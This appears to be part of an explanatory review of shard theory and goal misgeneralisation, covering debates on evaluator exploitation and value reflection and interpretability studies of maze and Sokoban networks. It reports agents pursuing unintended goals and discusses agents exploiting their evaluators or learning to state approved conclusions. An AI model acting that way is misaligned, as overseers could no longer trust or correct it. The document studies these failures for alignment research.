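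The reply distinguishes the motives, but the results could still be the same. In the simple model, an agent that compares five random plans for each of 200,000 decisions also considers a million plans in total, so it has the same 63% chance of meeting one that exploits its evaluator. Considering a few plans at a time protects the agent only if the generative model rarely suggests dangerous ones, a point Shah also made.

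Turner expects reflection to provide this protection. An agent that can predict the effects of its own thinking can recognise that searching for inputs that trick its diamond shard would not produce diamonds, and so avoid searching for them. People avoid some lines of thought for similar reasons. But Turner agreed with Wei Dai that people sometimes fall for ideas that exploit their judgement. The commenter tailcalled suggested that the hard-working boy might read some popular neuroscience, conclude that surgery would cure his distraction, and ask a friend to operate. Turner accepted that the boy could make such a mistake but stressed that the boy would not be looking for it.

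Shah doubted that looking for mistakes can always be easily separated from stumbling on them. In his example, an AI that values diamonds considers a cheaper manufacturing process that leaves some impurities. It has to decide how impure a diamond can be, and every search for greater efficiency favours loosening that definition. The AI could protect its concept of a diamond by reflecting carefully, but a grader-optimiser could also have an evaluator that rejects plans to deceive it.

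Bidding also creates a risk that one shard could influence how another responds to a plan. In Turner's example, a luxury-goods shard favours buying a golden laptop and emphasises that the purchase would stimulate the economy, which appeals to an altruism shard. Turner thinks this is what people usually call motivated reasoning, and that it should disappear once an agent is intelligent enough for its shards to reach a settlement.

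### Whether shards would merge into one objective

Filan (2023) introduced an AXRP interview with Pope by asking whether superhuman AI would ruthlessly optimise one coherent objective or have a mishmash of desires that depend on context. A mishmash might also become a single objective. Theorists usually model such an objective with expected utility. The agent gives each outcome a number, called its utility, and takes the action with the highest average utility, weighted by each outcome's probability.

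According to coherence arguments, an agent that cannot be described this way will sometimes lose out by its own standards. Suppose an agent's cheese shard is stronger in the kitchen and its coin shard is stronger in the shop. In the kitchen, it pays one token to swap its coin for cheese. In the shop, it pays another token to swap the cheese back for the coin. Each round trip leaves it with the same coin and two fewer tokens. If both shards favour having tokens, a fixed policy of keeping the coin would be better for both, so an agent that noticed the pattern would have a reason to adopt that policy.

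This argument assumes that the agent doesn't care where it is. Somebody who wants cheese when in the kitchen and coins when in the shop gets something for both payments. A utility function that includes location describes this behaviour, and reflection gives the agent no reason to change it. Even if the payments are a waste, the pressure to merge is weak unless the agent often makes these round trips.

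An agent can also become more consistent while its shards stay separate, as when a person's concern for their health keeps them away from the sweet shop. Turner describes an otherwise kind man who becomes abusive whenever he enters a particular holiday home. Because he knows this, he can stay away. Similarly, a shard that takes complete control only when the agent sees a certain QR code might make no difference in the long run. In each case, the agent must recognise the trigger in advance and be able to avoid it.

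The alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis argues that people have a planner that tries to satisfy the weighted preferences of all their shards. He points out that people can quickly change long-standing behavior. Someone who has given to local charities since childhood may stop after reading about utilitarianism, the view that one should do whatever produces the most well-being overall. Someone convinced that pigs are sentient may give up pork, and a person trapped in a totalitarian state could learn to display whatever values the authorities require. Ruthenis argues that a newly formed shard should be too weak to override old ones this quickly without such a planner. He considers it plausible that AI systems will develop the same way.

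Ruthenis's examples are good evidence that deliberation can override habits, but weaker evidence that it serves one objective. New beliefs alone could explain some of them. For example, someone who already disliked cruelty could stop eating pork after coming to believe that eating it is cruel, without needing a new planner. Ruthenis also acknowledges that the planner doesn't always run, and that a strong enough trigger, such as trauma or love for a child, can overrule it.

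He also points out that many shards don't contain preferences that a planner could add up. A fear of spiders might be an unwanted reflex to remove or a general preference for a world with fewer spiders. A person brought up with moral rules could treat them as values in their own right or as rough guides to making people happy. More than one interpretation may be valid, so the same shards could lead to different objectives.

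Assumptions about the planner can also build in the conclusion. In *I don’t think the GPS “searches over all relevant plans”*, a discussion of a general-purpose search that serves shards, one participant objected to the assumption that the search covers all relevant plans. The model's author replied that this assumption was not central, since an earlier version had worked without it. The objector answered that the model still contained an unjustified argmin, a step that selects whatever gives the lowest value of some quantity, and that this step would be the reason if the problems of grader-optimisation reappeared. The objection to the argmin is reasonable if the model is meant to show that shards lead to global maximisation, because a planner that minimises the shards' combined resistance already has a single objective.

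Shards could also merge by trading. Turner imagines an agent with one shard that favours diamonds and another that favours staples, and comets that vary in how much of each they can supply. Suppose the first comet can provide 10 diamonds or 4 staples, and the second can provide 4 diamonds or 10 staples. If the agent divides each comet equally between the two uses, it gets 7 diamonds and 7 staples. If it uses the first comet for diamonds and the second for staples, it gets 10 of each, so both shards gain from the trade.

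The agreement is equivalent to maximising

*w* × diamonds + staples

for any *w* between 0.4 and 2.5. The agent now acts on one consistent objective, but that objective includes both of the things its shards favoured, and this choice alone doesn't reveal how much weight each has. Turner expects a wide range of shard-based agents to settle into maximising expected utility. He regards this as a fairly mild claim, since the agent would have constructed the utility function as a yardstick for its own decisions. The claim says little about what the function would contain.

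### Soares's critique of the diamond proposal

Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that learns to value diamonds in training and preserves that value through reflection. Developers reward the AI for reaching diamonds in increasingly difficult tasks, such as walking to a diamond, winning chess games against itself and getting through real mazes. Once it can predict how its own values might change, it rejects plans that would make it care less about diamonds, because they would lead to fewer diamonds. Finally, its shards negotiate a joint objective. Turner does not expect the result to be a pure diamond maximiser, which he calls "extremely hard and anti-natural" to produce.

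Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, responded with *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*. He argued that tasks that require an AI to think will also reward goals unrelated to diamonds, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Turner agreed that other shards would form, but said the diamond shard could still survive and strongly influence the joint objective.

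Soares also expected the interest in diamonds to split into interests in glittering things, in stones cut in a certain style, or in being near diamonds rather than in diamonds existing. Turner asked why these would replace an interest in diamonds instead of accompanying it. He still considered a badly formed diamond shard one of the main ways his proposal could fail, but saw it as a research question that fairly simple changes to training might solve. The proposal makes an interest in being near diamonds more likely, because it rewards the agent for being near one at the end of each task.

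The most important disagreement is about reflection. Soares argued that an agent's final objective depends heavily on how it resolves its internal conflicts. People who could never kill a hundred thousand others one by one might still drop a nuclear bomb. On reflection, they could decide to care more about people they can't see, or less about those in front of them. The strength of their feelings doesn't settle which they will choose. A person may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only faintly uneasy about it, yet eventually side with the unease.

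Turner replied that the enjoyment in this example can disappear because it is strong in the moment but plays little part in reflection, and because it conflicts directly with influences that play a larger part, such as kindness. It doesn't follow that every value can disappear. A strong diamond shard would count against a joint objective that produced no diamonds, so the agent would not adopt such an objective.

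This works only if the diamond shard is active when the agent reflects. As in the two-action example, what the agent learned in mazes would carry over only through shared features, and a maze may share few features with a decision about what to value. Another contributor to the discussion expected the final objective to come mostly from the one or few shards most closely tied to planning, such as those for doing science or seeking power. Other shards would be like the urge to eat ice cream on seeing it, which a person plans around without considering ice cream morally valuable. A further contributor suggested also training the agent while it reflects, by rewarding it when its reflection favours diamonds. But if the reward depends on the conclusions the agent states, it might just learn to state the approved ones.

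The participants also argued about the parallel with evolution, which gave people separate drives, such as wanting sex and wanting to protect their children, rather than a single drive to leave descendants. One commenter observed that people have not stopped having children as they have become more capable. Another replied that more educated and richer people tend to have smaller families, that contraception separates sex from reproduction, and that birth rates below replacement eventually lead to no descendants. The first answered that this is still far from MIRI's view, which he described as near-certainty that an AI trained to care about people would end up not caring about them at all. The parallel supports Soares's claim that a collection of drives can drift away from what it was selected for. It is weaker evidence against Turner, because his proposal relies on the agent itself wanting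 diamonds and protecting that value, and few people have ever set out to maximise their descendants.

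## A maze-solving network with more than one goal

Nobody has built Turner's diamond agent, but researchers have trained simpler agents that learned a goal their developers did not intend, and have examined the internals of one of them. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal other than the one intended in training. This differs from a loss of competence, in which the agent gets stuck or acts at random.

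### Coins, keys and a wall that isn't solid

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When Langosco and colleagues moved it elsewhere, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

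In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests and earned a reward only for opening chests. It trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by comparing two explanations of an agent's path τ through a test level. One explanation is that the agent was pursuing some reward function, and the other is that it was following a fixed policy with no goal. If the agent earns little reward, but on average

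*p*_agent(τ) > *p*_device(τ),

it counts as pursuing the wrong goal. On a small grid, this method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy which walked to the goal's old position was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a policy that got stuck when its starting point moved. The definition concerns behaviour only, and the paper says that its experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

One CoinRun experiment does bear on the mechanism. The training method, PPO, trains a policy alongside a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest at the end wall, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then let the agent pass through the wall. An agent that chose its moves by the critic's estimates would have stayed at the wall or returned to it, but this one kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. So if the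 policy searches over plans, it does not use the critic to evaluate them.

The agent may not represent the coin. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained two programs to decide when a more capable agent should take over. The program that received the game image handed over control 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other program received only activations from the CoinRun agent's second-to-last layer. It handed over control 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, and tended to do so near ledges. This suggests those activations contain no usable information about the coin, though earlier layers might.

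*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) applies a formal test of intention to the same game. The original agent would not change its behaviour if somebody guaranteed it the coin, so by this test it did not intend to get it. An agent trained with coins in many places adapts to the coin's position, but the test would not show whether this second agent searches or follows a rule such as "move toward the coin".

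### Choosing between the cheese and the corner

Langosco and colleagues also trained 15 networks to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese, following an idea of Hubinger's. When training network *n*, they always placed the cheese somewhere in the top-right *n*×*n* squares. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), a project that Turner supervised, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied network 5. Their study is the closest thing to a direct test of whether a trained network has context-dependent goals, as shard theory predicts.

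The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. It receives a picture of the whole maze, has no memory between moves, and outputs a probability for each move. It learned to steer a mouse to the cheese in nearly every training maze. When the cheese can be anywhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it, sometimes heads for the top-right corner instead, and in a few mazes reaches neither.

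These mazes have no loops, so exactly one direct route connects any two squares. The routes to the cheese and to the corner often start the same and then split at what the researchers call the decision square. They ran the network on 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and cheese outside the training region. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and turns the total into a probability, predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time using only three distances.

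| Distance | Weight | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right corner, straight line | −1.405 | 75.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, in steps | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | −0.516 | 81.7% |

All the weights are negative, so the mouse is less likely to reach the cheese when any of these distances is longer. Predicting from the three distances avoids more than a third of the errors made by always guessing the same outcome. Some errors would remain even with a perfect understanding of the network, because the mouse's moves are drawn at random from the network's probabilities.

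The cheese's distance from the corner has the largest effect. The project's original write-up, also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, describes one maze where the mouse makes a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, and another where it won't go two squares out of its way for cheese farther from the corner. Shard theory would predict this, because every reward in training came from cheese near the corner.

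The third distance matters for a different reason. Suppose the mouse simply wanted both things, valued the cheese at *C* and the corner at *K*, and discounted each by a factor γ for every step needed to get there. It would choose the cheese whenever

*C*γ^(steps to cheese) > *K*γ^(steps to corner).

Mini and colleagues report that straight-line distance, which this rule leaves out, predicts the mouse's behaviour even when the number of steps is held fixed. They conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the goal of getting it.

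The evidence for this is weak. The two distances to the cheese are strongly correlated (0.89), and leaving out the straight-line one lowers accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. Grietzer and Turner's more detailed analysis, *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent* (2023), found that leaving it out did not lower accuracy in a second batch of 10,000 runs. Mini and colleagues also fitted the regression to 13 of the 15 networks, including number 5. The weight on straight-line distance to the cheese was negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one, whereas the weights on the other two distances were negative in all 13.

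The simple discounting rule also implies that the number of steps to the corner should matter, but that distance alone predicted the mouse's choice slightly worse than always guessing "cheese". A more complicated objective might still fit. Grietzer and Turner suggested one in which the mouse gains more value each turn the closer it is to the corner, gains a fixed amount for reaching the cheese, and doesn't know that the cheese ends the game. They doubted that such a model would predict the details but did not test it. The statistics therefore show that the mouse's choice depends on context, but they don't rule out a single objective that includes that context.

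### Eleven channels that track the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network produces 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese and found 11 channels whose positive activations moved with it. They then replaced the activations in these channels with activations from a different maze.

Across 200 mazes, this changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour largely by carrying information about the cheese's location. They appear to carry other information too, since otherwise the second figure should have been zero.

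The contrast is smaller when averaged over every open square in 30 mazes. Patching changed the move probabilities by an average of 1.26% when the cheese location was random and 0.88% when it was the same. Patching 11 other channels chosen at random changed them by 0.54% and 0.60%, respectively. Turner thought the difference between 1.26% and 0.88% was smaller than he would expect if the original channels tracked only cheese. The average may understate the importance of these channels, since it does not distinguish a large change at one crucial fork from many tiny changes elsewhere.

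The researchers also made a steering vector, the "cheese vector", from the layer's activations at the start of a maze with and without the cheese. Subtracting this vector at every step made the mouse much less likely to turn toward the cheese. It usually behaved much as it did when the maze had no cheese. The vector also worked in other mazes if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position. Adding the vector had no effect, perhaps because the network already detected the cheese.

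A similar vector for the top-right corner had the opposite pattern. Adding it drew the mouse toward the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. When the researchers subtracted the cheese vector and added the corner vector at the same time, they got both effects. This is some of the best evidence that the two attractions are at least partly separate inside the network, since edits to a single shared quantity might interfere with each other.

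### Redirecting the mouse with one activation

The layer contains 32,768 activations. Setting just one of them, in channel 55, to +5.5 often made the mouse go to the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, Mini and colleagues took the probability of each correct move on the direct route to a target *t* steps away and calculated the geometric mean,

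(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₜ)^(1/*t*).

In 13×13 mazes without cheese, the average probability of a correct move was 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. At those averages, editing all 11 channels roughly doubles the chance of making ten correct moves in a row, from about 1.3% to 2.6%, because the probabilities multiply. The mouse can also reach the target after a wrong move, so these are not its overall chances of success.

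Redirection worked best for targets near the route to the top-right corner. Turner roughly estimated that local edits succeeded about 50% of the time for the top left and 14% for the bottom right. Putting real cheese at the target worked better than any of the edits, so the network must also use information about the cheese that these 11 channels do not carry.

Commenters on the original write-up disputed whether channel 55 is part of a motivation or simply records where the cheese is. Turner replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for the whole circuit that attracts the mouse to a location, including this channel. Grietzer added that different channels seem to start different computations, each favouring the cheese under slightly different conditions. Grietzer's answer is more informative because further patching could test it. But changing where the network represents the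 cheese does not replace the goal of reaching cheese with another goal. Partial redirection also does not show whether the network searches, since simple rules would respond to the change too, as on the cheese grid.

### How later layers combine the influences

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy* (2023) examined the last convolutional layer of the same network. Channel 121 in that layer is usually strongly active when the route to the cheese starts by going up, and channel 73 when it starts by going right. When the cheese is in the training region, a high value in channel 121 almost always means that up is correct. The signal is much less reliable when the cheese is elsewhere, but when it is high, the mouse still goes up in 95% of mazes and usually misses the cheese.

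Editing channel 121 raised the mouse's success rate from 40% to 52% in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The post proposes that many components each make a particular move more likely and that the last layers add up these effects. If so, the final stage works much like a set of context-triggered subroutines. The improvement supports a causal role for this channel, but the addition in the last layers is still a hypothesis.

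*Exploring shard-like behavior* (2024) tested the network in mazes with no walls. Probes on nearly every layer could detect whether cheese was present, wherever the mouse was, but adding cheese changed the mouse's behaviour mainly when the two were close. The cheese's effect on the later layers' activations shrank sharply once the mouse was about four squares away diagonally. This is a clear case of information being present throughout a network but influencing behaviour only in some contexts. The experiment doesn't settle the dispute about straight-line distance, because without walls the number of steps and the straight-line distance increase together. Empty mazes are also unlike anything in the network's training.

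The difference between this network and the CoinRun agent probably comes from their training. The coin was always in the same place relative to the end of the level, so the agent could ignore it. The cheese moved around within a 5×5 region, so going to the corner was not enough to reach it. Networks 1 and 2, whose cheese hardly moved, did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5×5 region. More variation does not necessarily remove the attraction to the corner. Turner found that even network 15, trained with cheese anywhere in the top-right 15×15 squares, sometimes went to the corner instead of the cheese.

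### Whether the network finds paths

A mouse that relied only on a general preference for up and right would get stuck in dead ends. Channel 121 first stood out in a comparison of two mazes that differed by a single wall, which determined whether the route to the cheese began by going up or right. The channel's activation differed greatly between the two mazes, so by this stage the network has apparently computed something about the route, not just the direction of the cheese.

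In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) examined one of Langosco and colleagues' maze networks and found similar behaviour. In a maze without cheese, the network gave moving up a probability of over 80%. They then built a maze in which the mouse could go up, but the path to the top-right corner began to the left. The network gave moving left a probability of 96%. A simple preference for moving up cannot explain this result, though it comes from only one maze.

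Finding a path does not require search over plans. In a maze without loops, a program can repeatedly fill in dead ends other than the start and target until only the route between them remains, without ever comparing two routes. Each filling step depends only on neighbouring squares, so the network's layers might carry out part of this procedure. Mazes with several routes to the same target would better test whether the network searches over plans. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a version of the task that builds mazes from randomly placed blocks, which can leave more than one route open.

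In the discussion under Grietzer and Turner's analysis, Turner said that search was basically ruled out unless the architecture changed considerably, because deep convolutional networks are an awkward way to represent it. A commenter answered that the network and its task were too simple to reveal much about more capable agents, and offered an even bet that DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment, would reach the cheese more than 90% of the time after the same training. Turner said he would be somewhat surprised by that result. He added that the original network was large enough for its task, since a version with a quarter as many channels per layer also learned to reach the cheese every time. A lack of capacity therefore probably does not explain the network's mixed goals, but this does not show how an agent with a different architecture would behave.

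A thesis project at the University of Cape Town, *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, studied an agent that must collect blue, green and red keys in order before it can reach a gem. Even with all the locks removed, the agent went for the blue key first 93% of the time. Unlike in the cheese network, the same channels responded to all the targets, at different levels of activation. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made the agent go for the green key first 94% of the time, and it still navigated well.

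Probes identified the agent's current target with 99.3% accuracy in a middle layer, while probes for the direction of movement were most accurate in a later layer, at 67.3%. The agent seems to settle on a target first and then work out the direction. It keeps to the same order of targets when the locks are gone, so the order appears to be a habit, but it can use the same navigation process for several targets. These experiments covered one small network, and some of the edits produced activations outside its normal range.

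## A Sokoban-playing network that learned to plan

The maze network had only one direct route to each target, so it had little opportunity to compare plans. Better evidence of planning comes from networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle game where the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target.

Stepping into a box pushes it one square in the same direction. The player can't pull a box or push two at once, so some mistakes are permanent, such as pushing a box into a corner. Most studies use a version with an 8×8 playable area, four boxes and four targets. The agent earns 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing a box off a target, earns 10 for finishing the level and loses a small amount for each step. An agent that always goes for the nearest point can easily make the level impossible to finish.

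### The DRC network

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, asked whether a network could learn to plan without being given a model of the game or a search procedure. The memory of their network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), carries over from one move to the next. It consists of channels laid out like the board, so each square has its own set of numbers. Each layer updates a square's numbers mainly from those of the squares around it. The DRC(3,3) version has three layers and runs through them three times before each move, using the same weights on each pass, or tick.

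After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of unseen levels. A large ResNet, a deep convolutional network without memory, solved 96%. Three networks structured like a planning algorithm solved between 56% and 84%.

Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to cope with new layouts, learn from relatively little data, and do better with more time to think. They tested the last of these by making the network wait at the start of a level before it could move, and it solved considerably more levels.

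Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC(3,3) and found that six of these thinking steps raised its success rate by 4.7%. The network also walks in circles before an irreversible push, which gives it more steps to compute. The plans that probes read from its activations changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times. That suggests the circling is useful, but extra time would also help a set of heuristics that needs several passes to settle.

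### Reading a plan from the activations

Bush and colleagues looked for more direct evidence inside a DRC(3,3). By their definition, an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is guided by them when it acts. They guessed that the network would store a plan as marks on the board instead of a list of moves, and trained probes to read two kinds of mark. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would step onto it again and from which direction. The other predicted whether the agent would push a box off it and in which direction. The simplest probes read only the 32 activations that one layer holds for one square.

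Since the answer for most squares is "never", Bush and colleagues measured success with the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and reaches 1 for perfect prediction. Probes using the second layer's activations at a single square scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for the four box directions. Probes using only the square's raw contents scored 0 for three of the directions and 0.31 for the fourth. This is a weak baseline, because one square's contents reveal almost nothing about where a box will go. When both kinds of probe used a 3×3 patch, the raw-board scores rose to between 0.40 and 0.42, while the activation scores rose only to 0.93 or 0.94. The network therefore seems to store each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

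Even a 3×3 patch leaves out most of the board. The comparison shows that the network has gathered information from farther away, but not how it chose the route.

Probes for a list of moves did much worse. Bush and colleagues trained a probe on all of a layer's activations to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. It did only slightly better than a probe trained on the raw board. Researchers who had looked for plans only as lists of moves could easily have concluded that the network had none.

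To see how plans form, Bush and colleagues drew the box predictions as arrows on the board after each tick. Chains of arrows, often several at a time, grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they met. This resembles bidirectional search, which explores from both ends of a problem. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, the arrows predicted its later actions steadily better.

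The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is less direct. In one level, the first arrows led a box into a corridor where it would have cut the agent off from another box and its target, but a longer route replaced them over the next few ticks. In other levels, two boxes initially had routes to the same target, and the network then rerouted one to a free target. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the plan changed to go around it. But when they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed in only three of the five examples they present, whereas a procedure that kept comparing routes by length would have switched in all five. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching.

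A test with corridors gives stronger evidence of look-ahead. Each corridor has a target with a box beside it at the entrance, and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns a point at once but seals the corridor. To solve at least half the levels, the agent needed no thinking steps at corridor length 2, one at length 6, two at length 10 and three at length 14. A rule that recognised the entrance from its surroundings would work equally well at any length. The results fit a process that spreads along the corridor a few squares at a time, and the decoded plans extend backward from the far end during the thinking steps.

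### Changing the plan

Bush and colleagues then tested whether the marks control behaviour. They designed levels that could be solved by a short route or a long one, and the agent normally took the short one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with vectors from untrained probes.

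| Layer | Agent takes the long path | Same, untrained vectors | Box goes the long way | Same, untrained vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The plans clearly influence behaviour, though merely disturbing the activations with untrained vectors can also sometimes send the agent the long way. The researchers also reapplied the "never" vectors at every step, so the experiment tests whether the agent follows a plan that they keep in place. This is easier than replacing a plan once and leaving the network to carry it out.

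Interventions were less reliable on ordinary difficult levels. Taufeeque and colleagues used a more precise edit and changed the direction of a box push as intended 49.3% of the time. The success rate rose to 82.5% when they only required that any of the three alternative directions work without obviously trapping the box. Edits seemed less likely to work when the new push would trap a box, as one would expect if the network checks plans for dead ends. But the researchers point out that they edited only one square, so the rest of the stored plan still conflicted with the edit.

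Another experiment by Bush and colleagues shows that different parts of a plan constrain one another. They used 200 corridor levels that the agent never solved without thinking steps. In some runs, they edited only the mark for the entrance, to indicate that the agent would later walk through it. Making this edit at the second layer often led the agent to push the nearby box out of the way and solve the level, although the edit contained no information about where that box should go.

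*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) used this research to test AI scientists. Chung also co-wrote the original study. Du and Chung gave a trained Sokoban network to six AI agents in a simulated research community called Station and asked them whether the network plans. The agents had no web access. Du and Chung divided the original paper's findings into 11 parts. Over three runs, the agents recovered an average of 8.33 parts (75.8%), while other automated research systems recovered between 6.1% and 19.2%.

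The agents were best at finding information that probes could decode and weaker on interventions. They did not discover that the network plans from both ends. Their success suggests that the probing results don't depend on one team's choices. The replication isn't fully independent, because the score measured agreement with the original paper, which the language models may have seen in training. Memory alone probably doesn't explain the result, since the competing systems used some of the same models and recovered far less.

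### When planning appears, and in which networks

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps. Probes could read the marks for agent and box movements from early in training. The copies in which probes read them well were also the ones that benefited from thinking steps. This correlation is expected if the marks are part of the planning process, but many abilities improve early in training, so it is weaker evidence than the interventions.

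Results from networks with other structures bear on the prediction that memory and reusable weights favour search. A DRC with one layer and nine ticks solved 84.9% of unseen levels after 100 million steps, and five thinking steps let it solve an extra 0.8% of medium-difficulty levels. A DRC with nine layers and one tick solved 94.2% of unseen levels, and thinking steps let it solve an extra 5.3% of the medium-difficulty levels. Both had readable plans that became more accurate with time. The second network has many more weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repetition, but it does show that a network can learn this kind of planning without repeating its layers within a move.

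A 24-block ResNet is a tougher test, because it has no memory between moves and each block has its own weights. Its plans for the boxes became easier to read through about the tenth block, and its plans for the agent's own movement through about the sixteenth. Bush and colleagues show four levels in which the box plan developed from block to block, and in two of them it was correct by the tenth. Interventions also worked, especially in the first block. Recurrence may make planning easier to learn, but this preliminary evidence suggests that planning doesn't require it on a small board.

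The results were less clear in a simplified version of Pac-Man. Probes showed little sign of a plan for the whole episode, but could predict which squares a DRC(3,3) would visit in the next 16 steps. The decoded paths often led to a nearby pill or a ghost the agent could eat. Sokoban may be unusually suitable for the kind of planning that Bush and colleagues found, because its boxes and targets are obvious starting points at both ends of a plan.

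### How the network builds and prunes a path

Probes show that a plan exists and roughly how it grows, but they don't show which weights produce it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a later study from Taufeeque's group at the research organisation FAR.AI, traced much of the mechanism in the DRC(3,3) that the group had trained for two billion steps.

The researchers could read the plan from the network's channels without a probe. Of the 96 channels in its three layers, they classified 59 as path channels. Most of these channels each represent one direction of movement, and a high activation at a square means a box or the agent will move that way from there. Erasing what the path channels had stored from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing the same information from only 37 path channels, chosen at random,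 still reduced it by 41.3%.

Short-term path channels hold moves for roughly the next 10 steps, while long-term ones hold moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. The network can therefore plan to push one box right from a square now and another box down from the same square later. After the first push, the second plan moves into the short-term channels.

The network extends a path with kernels, the small filters of its convolutional layers. First, kernels applied to the picture of the board activate a few squares next to boxes and targets. Plan-extension kernels then extend paths from these squares. For example, if a square is active in the "push right" channel, the forward kernel activates the square to its right in the same channel. A backward kernel extends a path from the target toward the box. Other kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, which lets the path turn. Their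 weights are smaller, so paths tend to go straight until something blocks them.

Walls and targets contribute negative values that stop paths from extending and also remove bad routes. In a 20×20 level the researchers built, a path growing back from the target reaches a fork and continues straight, because straight extension is stronger. It then hits a wall, turns, and runs into another wall. The negative value there spreads back along the path, square by square, until the route weakens at the fork and the other branch can grow.

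To test this explanation, the researchers forced the activations at the second wall to be positive. The network stopped backtracking and drew a path straight through the wall. The same kind of edit in 512 levels kept the neighbouring part of a path from fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones.

If two routes for the same box remain, the winner-takes-all mechanism leaves only one active. At each square, the short-term channels for different directions suppress each other, so a slightly stronger channel soon suppresses the others completely. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the connections between the "down" and "right" channels left both routes active.

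This mechanism appeared after about 19 million training steps, less than 1% of the total. Four more networks trained from different random seeds also developed path channels, extension kernels and the same kind of competition, though less clearly in some than in others. The five networks resembled one another more than the ten Pythia runs did, perhaps because a grid with strictly local rules of movement leaves a convolutional network fewer good ways to plan.

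### Why plans fade on large boards

The network trained only on small boards, and the activation of a path weakens as the path grows. On a 40×40 board, paths faded out after 10 to 15 squares. How quickly the activation fades depends on the strength of the kernels. Suppose each square passes on 85% of its activation. After 5 squares 44% remains, and after 15 only 9%. If all the kernel weights were 20% larger, each square would pass on 102% and the path would not fade. If they were 40% larger, each square would pass on 119%, and small errors would grow as well.

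The real network is more complicated, but it responded similarly. When the researchers multiplied the weights that maintain and update its memory by 1.2, it could solve zigzag levels on boards as large as 25×25, compared with 15×15 before. It also solved the level with the fork at 40×40, while the original network failed at 30×30. With a factor of 1.4, the plan on the 40×40 board got stuck in a loop and activations elsewhere changed chaotically.

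These failures show that the network's planning procedure is more general than its performance on large boards suggests. The original weights could extend a path in any direction and around obstacles, but they were tuned for the distances in training. Someone who saw only the failures might have wrongly concluded that the network had just memorised patterns.

### Whether anything in the network scores plans

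The network clearly represents alternatives, the first of the four properties of search. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no evidence that the network held several plans at once or had a way to choose between them. The later study found both by examining the connections between channels.

It also evaluates routes in a modest sense, because it abandons one that leads into a wall. But it doesn't seem to compare routes by how much reward they would bring. The researchers built a level with two routes to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7, and started the network with both almost complete. When each had two squares left to fill in, the network chose the longer route. When the longer route had three left instead, it chose the shorter one. The network normally chooses short routes because they connect sooner, not because it counts steps.

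This makes it hard to identify a distinct evaluator. Like the CoinRun agent, the network has a critic, but the critic takes the network's state as input after planning has finished, and the network does not use the critic's estimate to choose a move. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a probe to find the value of each plan, but it failed. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and select the one with the highest predicted value.

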